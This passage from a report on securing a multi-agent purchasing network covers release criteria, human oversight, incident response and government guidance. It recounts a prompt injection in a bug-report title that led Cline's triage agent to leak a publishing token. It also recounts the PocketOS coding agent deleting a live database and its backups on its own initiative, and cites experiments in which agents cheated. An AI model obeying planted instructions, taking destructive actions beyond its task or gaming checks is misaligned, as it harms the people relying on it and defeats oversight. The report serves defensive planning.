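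The bound is too optimistic if the runs are not independent. If testers use 30 documents ten times each, and each document always gives the same result, they have only 30 independent results, and the bound rises to 9.5 percent. Repeating a failed batch is also misleading. A network that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 runs, but if developers can repeat the batch up to ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 40 percent. Developers should fix the number of runs in advance and report every batch.

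Errors in scoring also matter when failures are this rare. After Hagag and colleagues corrected their AI judges' verdicts, they checked a tenth of the remaining logs and found discrepancies in 7 percent, which is too many to establish a failure rate near 1 percent. For payments, a program can instead check where the simulated money went.

None of these calculations applies to an attacker, who searches for a document that works instead of picking one at random. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 2.8 percent of attempts to break a model's safeguards succeeded, and the rate for the most resistant model was 0.3 percent. But if attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them against that model would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Participants also varied greatly in skill and persistence. About three-quarters of the 4,508 never succeeded, while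 the others averaged 133 successes each. Because a success rate alone is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do, test reports should also state who attacked the system, what they knew and how long they tried.

### Release criteria for the purchasing network

The owners should agree on the limits before they see any results. The values here are illustrative, like the network itself.

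| Measure | Limit for release | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest loss | $0 to accounts that no person approved; $40,000 a day if a person has wrongly approved one | Testers control all six agents of a company |
| Price leaks | None in 3,000 runs | Agents of suppliers and other companies ask under many pretexts |
| Spread | Each agent that holds a false claim passes it to fewer than 0.5 others on average | The most persuasive wording found, planted in each agent in turn |
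| Time to isolation | Within 60 seconds of the trigger in all of 300 runs | Two agents repeat a claim that a check has shown to be false |
| False isolation | At most 15 in 40 simulated days, for all 24 agents together | Replay of harmless traffic, including busy days |
| Recovery | Orders by hand within two hours; clean notes within a working day | The newest backup is damaged and D still repeats the false claim |
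| Useful work | At least 95% of what the network completes without the defences | Ordinary orders |

The limit on spread means that a false claim reaches two agents on average, including the first. The limit on false isolation is based on a target of one wrongful isolation per agent in 40 days, or 24 for the whole network. A network that only just met this target would produce 15 or fewer wrongful isolations in less than one replay out of 20, so a result of 15 is good evidence that the true rate is below the target. Because false alarms tend to cluster, the owners may need a longer replay.

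The last row is needed because a network that does almost nothing can look secure. In the tests by An and colleagues, CAMEL resisted hijacking better than the other systems on coding tasks, but completed only 14 percent of those tasks when not under attack. For the same reason, the owners should not combine the measures into one score. Kavathekar and colleagues did so, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, got the highest score largely because it refused so often.

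If the network misses a limit, the developers should fix the cause and test again with new documents, because a fix may work only on the documents that exposed the fault.

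## Operating the system and answering for it

A network meets its release criteria with a particular set of models, tools, partners and staff, all of which will change. Each company therefore needs a named operator who releases the agents in stages, keeps measuring them against the criteria, re-examines the map after every change, rehearses isolation and recovery, responds to incidents, and revokes agents' credentials when retiring them.

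### Release in stages

After the limited trial at company A, the purchasing network could add company B, then C and D, then the remaining suppliers, and only then raise the daily payment cap from $10,000 to $40,000. Each stage changes one thing, so the cause of any new kind of failure is easier to find. If the four companies together make 20 payments a day, collecting the 300 clean payments that indicate a rate of ordinary errors below about 1 percent takes 15 working days. If the network misses a criterion, it goes back one stage.

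The operator can measure some criteria on live work, such as wrongful isolations and completed orders. Others need testing every few months, such as the greatest loss an attacker can cause by controlling all of a company's agents.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a release of this kind. In October 2025 GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, gave its own developers two coding agents. The developers could use the agents only on low-risk systems and could not connect them to MCP servers. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a route to approved servers, and had testers attack these controls. The next phase extends the agents to developers at other agencies, and later to outside contractors.

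### Changes that call for new tests

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All stages, starting with single agents, and the alarm thresholds |
| New tool, or a changed tool description | Every agent that can call the tool, and every route from it to an action nobody can undo |
| Changed prompt | That agent alone, then with each neighbour |
| New memory store, or longer storage | Planted false entries and rollback |
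| New partner, or a partner's new contact agent | Links across the boundary, spread and joint votes |
| Changed limit or alarm threshold | That limit, and the replay of a busy but harmless day |

IMDA suggests a full review for material changes such as model updates, and a lighter one for minor changes such as refined prompts. The lighter review could miss a lot, since one added sentence was enough to make many agents cheat in Vaid's experiments. Company A should at least rerun an agent's own tests after every change to its prompt, which a program can do overnight.

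A vendor's model update counts as a change even if the four companies have changed nothing themselves. The measurements of how readily the agents accept false claims, how often they cheat and how many false alarms the monitors raise all come from the old version. Because A, B and C use the same vendor, an update can change 18 of the 24 agents at once. If the vendor allows it, these companies should switch a week apart, so that a flaw affects only six agents in the first week.

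Some vendors may change a model without notice, so A runs a small fixed set of tests every day. Suppose there are 50 tests and the agents normally fail 2 percent of them. An alarm set to go off at four or more failures in a day would go off by chance about once every 56 days. If the failure rate rose to 10 percent, the alarm would have a 75 percent chance of going off on the first day.

New partners change the network even if every existing agent stays the same. In the version with the planner at the centre of each company, a fifth company would raise the spread ratio from 0.69 to 0.86, because each contact agent gains a neighbour. A sixth would raise it to 1.04, just above the threshold. Joint votes during routine repairs need six participants, so companies that expand the network for these votes should also remove some of the links between their contact agents. Connecting the contact agents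 in a ring would lower the ratio to 0.55.

Agents can also come to depend on one another without anyone deciding that they should. *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, by ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and five partner agencies, describes an organization that gives a procurement agent broad access and checks its permissions only at first deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. To find such dependence early, the operator can compare the map each month with the logs of which agents read other agents' output.

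### Where people belong

Suppose company A's agents take 160 actions a day that could do harm: 100 messages to suppliers and partners, 40 new entries in the shared notes, 15 orders and 5 payments. If a buyer needs three minutes to check each one before approving it, the checks take a full eight-hour day. At ten seconds each, they take about 27 minutes, and a buyer with other work to do will probably drift towards that pace.

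The drift is hard to notice. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a buyer who approves everything unread is right 99.9 percent of the time and lets a bad action through about once in six working days. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take, since few rejections and quick decisions may mean they have stopped reading. But a careful reviewer of good agents would also reject few actions. A could check more reliably whether the buyer is reading by planting false requests, such as a payment to a changed account that the gateway would refuse anyway. If the buyer catches 20 out of 20, the true miss rate is probably below 14 percent.

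The table compares ways to use the buyer's time.

| Method | Daily work at company A | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 160 actions, 8 hours | Whatever a tired reviewer lets through |
| Approve exceptions, such as a changed account or an unusually large order | 6 actions at ten minutes each, 1 hour | Harm that the definition of an exception does not cover |
| Check a 5% sample of the rest afterwards | 8 actions, 24 minutes | Most single errors |
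| Watch, with authority to stop | Depends on how closely someone watches | Anything faster than a person |

Sampling is better at catching repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If 1 percent of the other 154 actions are faulty, sampling catches the first faulty one after about 13 working days on average. That may be soon enough for entries in the notes, which A can restore from a backup, but not for payments.

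Authority to stop an agent does not help when the harm is both fast and irreversible. ITPro reports an example from the founder of PocketOS, a startup whose coding agent was supposed to do routine work in a test environment. By the founder's account, the agent encountered a credential mismatch, tried to fix it on its own initiative, and deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command that took nine seconds. Nobody could have intervened in time, but a control outside the agent that required approval before deletion could have prevented the loss.

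Most systems will need a mixture of levels of human oversight. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Company A could sort its notes, orders and payments the same way.

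People should also decide which actions need approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise against leaving that decision to the agent, and IMDA suggests refusing an action when nobody is available to approve it. At company A, an invoice that arrives late on a Friday may then have to wait until Monday.

### Drills, incidents and retired agents

Each month, A's operator could isolate one agent without warning the staff. Each quarter, the staff could place orders by hand for a day and restore the notes from a backup. The manual day becomes more important over time because staff can lose basic skills when agents take over the work that used to train them, as IMDA warns. A team that met the two-hour limit for manual orders at release might need a whole day two years later.

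When something does go wrong, A's staff should know the procedure:

1. Anyone on duty may stop an agent or close A's end of a link, and nobody gets into trouble for a false alarm raised in good faith.
2. One named person takes charge, rates the severity and saves the evidence before repair begins.
3. That person warns the other companies within an hour, then contacts the bank, the affected suppliers and any authority that the law requires A to inform.
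4. The agents return only after staff have closed the route that the fault took.
5. Within two weeks, a review updates the map and adds the incident to the tests.

Much of this follows NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (Since an executive order of September 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) The agencies also recommend drills, a severity score and a channel through which outsiders can report problems. They also define near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. For example, if the gateway refuses a forged account number, A has lost nothing, but the forgery still got past the document filter. Near-misses are probably far more common than losses, so they reveal weak points sooner.

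The agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The deletion at PocketOS would count, but a payment caused by a forged price list would not. A's staff may not be able to tell these cases apart in the first hour, so A should treat them alike until it knows the cause.

To retire an agent, the operator should first revoke every key that the agent held or could read, then shut down the program, remove its agent card and tell the partners. The operator should keep the logs, since an attack may be discovered only later. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not listed.

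### The Cline incident of February 2026

Cline makes an AI coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), someone used a compromised publishing token to release version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026. The only change was an added script that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. By 11:23 a.m. Cline had published a clean version, marked the unauthorized one as deprecated and revoked the token. Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release delivered no malicious code. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

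Outside accounts explain how the attacker got the token. Cline had used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and the agent followed an instruction the attacker had put in the title of one report. isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* adds that Cline had since removed this agent's workflow but had not revoked its npm credential. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), the researcher Adnan Khan had already made the weakness public on 9 February, after getting no response to his reports.

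The operator's procedure would have had several chances to prevent or limit this:

- Map. A route led from a stranger's text through the sorting agent to the right to publish software.
- Outside reports. Someone responsible for reading them could have acted before Khan published, or in the eight days that followed.
- Retirement. If Cline had revoked the credential along with the workflow, the token would have been useless on 17 February.
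- Approval by exception. A new release reaches thousands of computers, so it deserves a second person's approval, enforced by the registry and not only by company policy.
- Drills. At an even rate of 500 downloads an hour, a response within one hour would have prevented about 3,500 of the 4,000. That requires someone on call at 3:26 in the morning.

This is a weak test of the procedure, because the right step is easy to find once the outcome is known. A company that waited 24 hours before installing any update of Cline would have avoided the unauthorized version, but the same rule would delay urgent security fixes. Company A could wait by default and let a named person make exceptions.

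### What the four companies would have to agree

Cline could revoke its own token but could not make its users remove OpenClaw. Each owner in the purchasing network also controls only part of the system, and when one owner takes care, the others get some of the benefit.

Suppose a better check on outgoing claims would cost company A $10,000 a year and reduce expected losses by $4,000 a year at each of the four companies. Together they would gain $16,000, but A would be $6,000 worse off, so it would not buy the check. If a measure costs c and each of n companies gains b, a self-interested owner buys it only when b > c, although the group benefits whenever nb > c. With four companies, no owner buys a measure that costs between b and 4b unless they share the cost. If the four split the cost of this check equally, each would pay $2,500 a year and gain $4,000.

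The companies could instead make a careless owner pay for its partners' losses. This also encourages care, but it gives the owner a reason to hide an incident, so owners who report promptly should pay less.

Wrongful isolation raises a similar problem. Suppose A has the deciding vote on excluding company B for a day and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker has captured B. Exclusion saves A, C and D $18,000 each if B has been captured and costs B $6,000 if it has not. If A alone had to compensate B, it would compare an expected gain of 0.2 × $18,000 = $3,600 with an expected cost of 0.8 × $6,000 = $4,800, and vote no. But the combined expected gain for A, C and D is $10,800, so a yes vote would be better. If accusers never paid anything, A could shut out B whenever doing so helped A in a negotiation. A joint fund can compensate companies for honest mistakes, with the accuser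 paying instead if it had no evidence.

With illustrative figures, the contract could contain these clauses:

1. Membership. Each company has one vote. A new member needs four signatures and a new round of tests.
2. Minimum defences. Every company keeps a payment gateway, a list of approved accounts that no agent can edit, and a two-person rule for changing phone numbers. An outside auditor checks these every year, tests for price leaks and collects the penalties for them.
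3. Shared costs. The companies split the cost of any defence whose total benefit exceeds its cost.
4. Changes. Each company gives ten working days' notice of a new model, tool or contact agent, or notice on the same day if the change is urgent.
5. Logs. Each company keeps its own full logs for a year. Both sides keep signed copies of every message between companies, and must hand over records of a disputed claim within four hours, with unrelated prices removed.
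6. Links. Any company may close its end of a link at once and must give its reason within an hour.
7. Exclusion. Two votes exclude a company until the end of the working day, and only people can extend this.
8. Wrongful exclusion. The joint fund pays the excluded company a fixed daily sum. Accusers that cannot produce signed evidence repay the fund.
9. Losses. A company that neglected a minimum defence pays for the resulting losses of its partners, up to a fixed limit. It pays half if it reported the incident within two hours.
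10. Drills. All four companies rehearse a split of the network twice a year.
11. Departure. A company that leaves revokes its agents' credentials, and the others revoke any access they gave those agents. It deletes its partners' confidential prices but keeps its logs until the year is over.

The companies also need to agree on terms with their model vendor. IMDA recommends that such contracts cover security, performance and data protection, and that customers ask the vendor for separate agent identities and logs of agents' tool calls. If the vendor refuses, a company can limit the product to less sensitive work. A single small customer may have little influence on a large vendor's terms, so A, B and C should negotiate together.

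### What governments ask

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance from ASD's ACSC on 1 May 2026. CISA co-wrote it with ASD's ACSC, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its recommendations are not legally binding. The strictest is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A company that followed it would, for example, let agents compare quotes but leave payments to its staff.

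The six agencies warn that one compromised agent can spread false information to others and exploit their trust. They recommend authenticating every message between agents and logging all exchanges together. They also suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions, but this adds little protection if the agents share a model. Some of the advice, such as having a central point authorize every request, assumes a single owner. The four companies have no such point, though each could set one up for its own six agents.

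Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published an expanded version in May. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

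The expanded version adds a section on risks that arise when agents interact. Agents may interpret the same request differently, pursue conflicting goals, or raise prices together without being told to collude. IMDA recommends testing agents both separately and together, having them exchange messages in fixed formats instead of free text, and limiting shared memory. A fixed format could have prevented the leak at the medical practice. IMDA acknowledges that testing is harder when agents belong to different organizations.

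NIST's work on interacting agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on agent standards. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes it as supporting industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for private companies. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists multi-agent systems as one of five proposed uses, but by October 2026 NIST had released only an annotated outline, for predictive AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the agents in a multi-agent system as working cooperatively, which does not fit the purchasing network, where one company's agents may be lying to another's.

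The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary too. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies note that some may also suit companies that deploy them. The agencies recommend restricting agents' interactions to intended channels so that the agents cannot coordinate without permission. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as an area for future work, so the companies do not yet have a standard division to use in their contract.

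The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. Organizations that deploy such systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep their logs for at least six months. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Buying steel is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably would not apply to the purchasing network unless the companies gave its agents a job that is. The Act has no separate rules for agents that act on one another's output, so if a false claim spreads from company B to company A, what B owes A will depend mainly on their contract and on general liability law.
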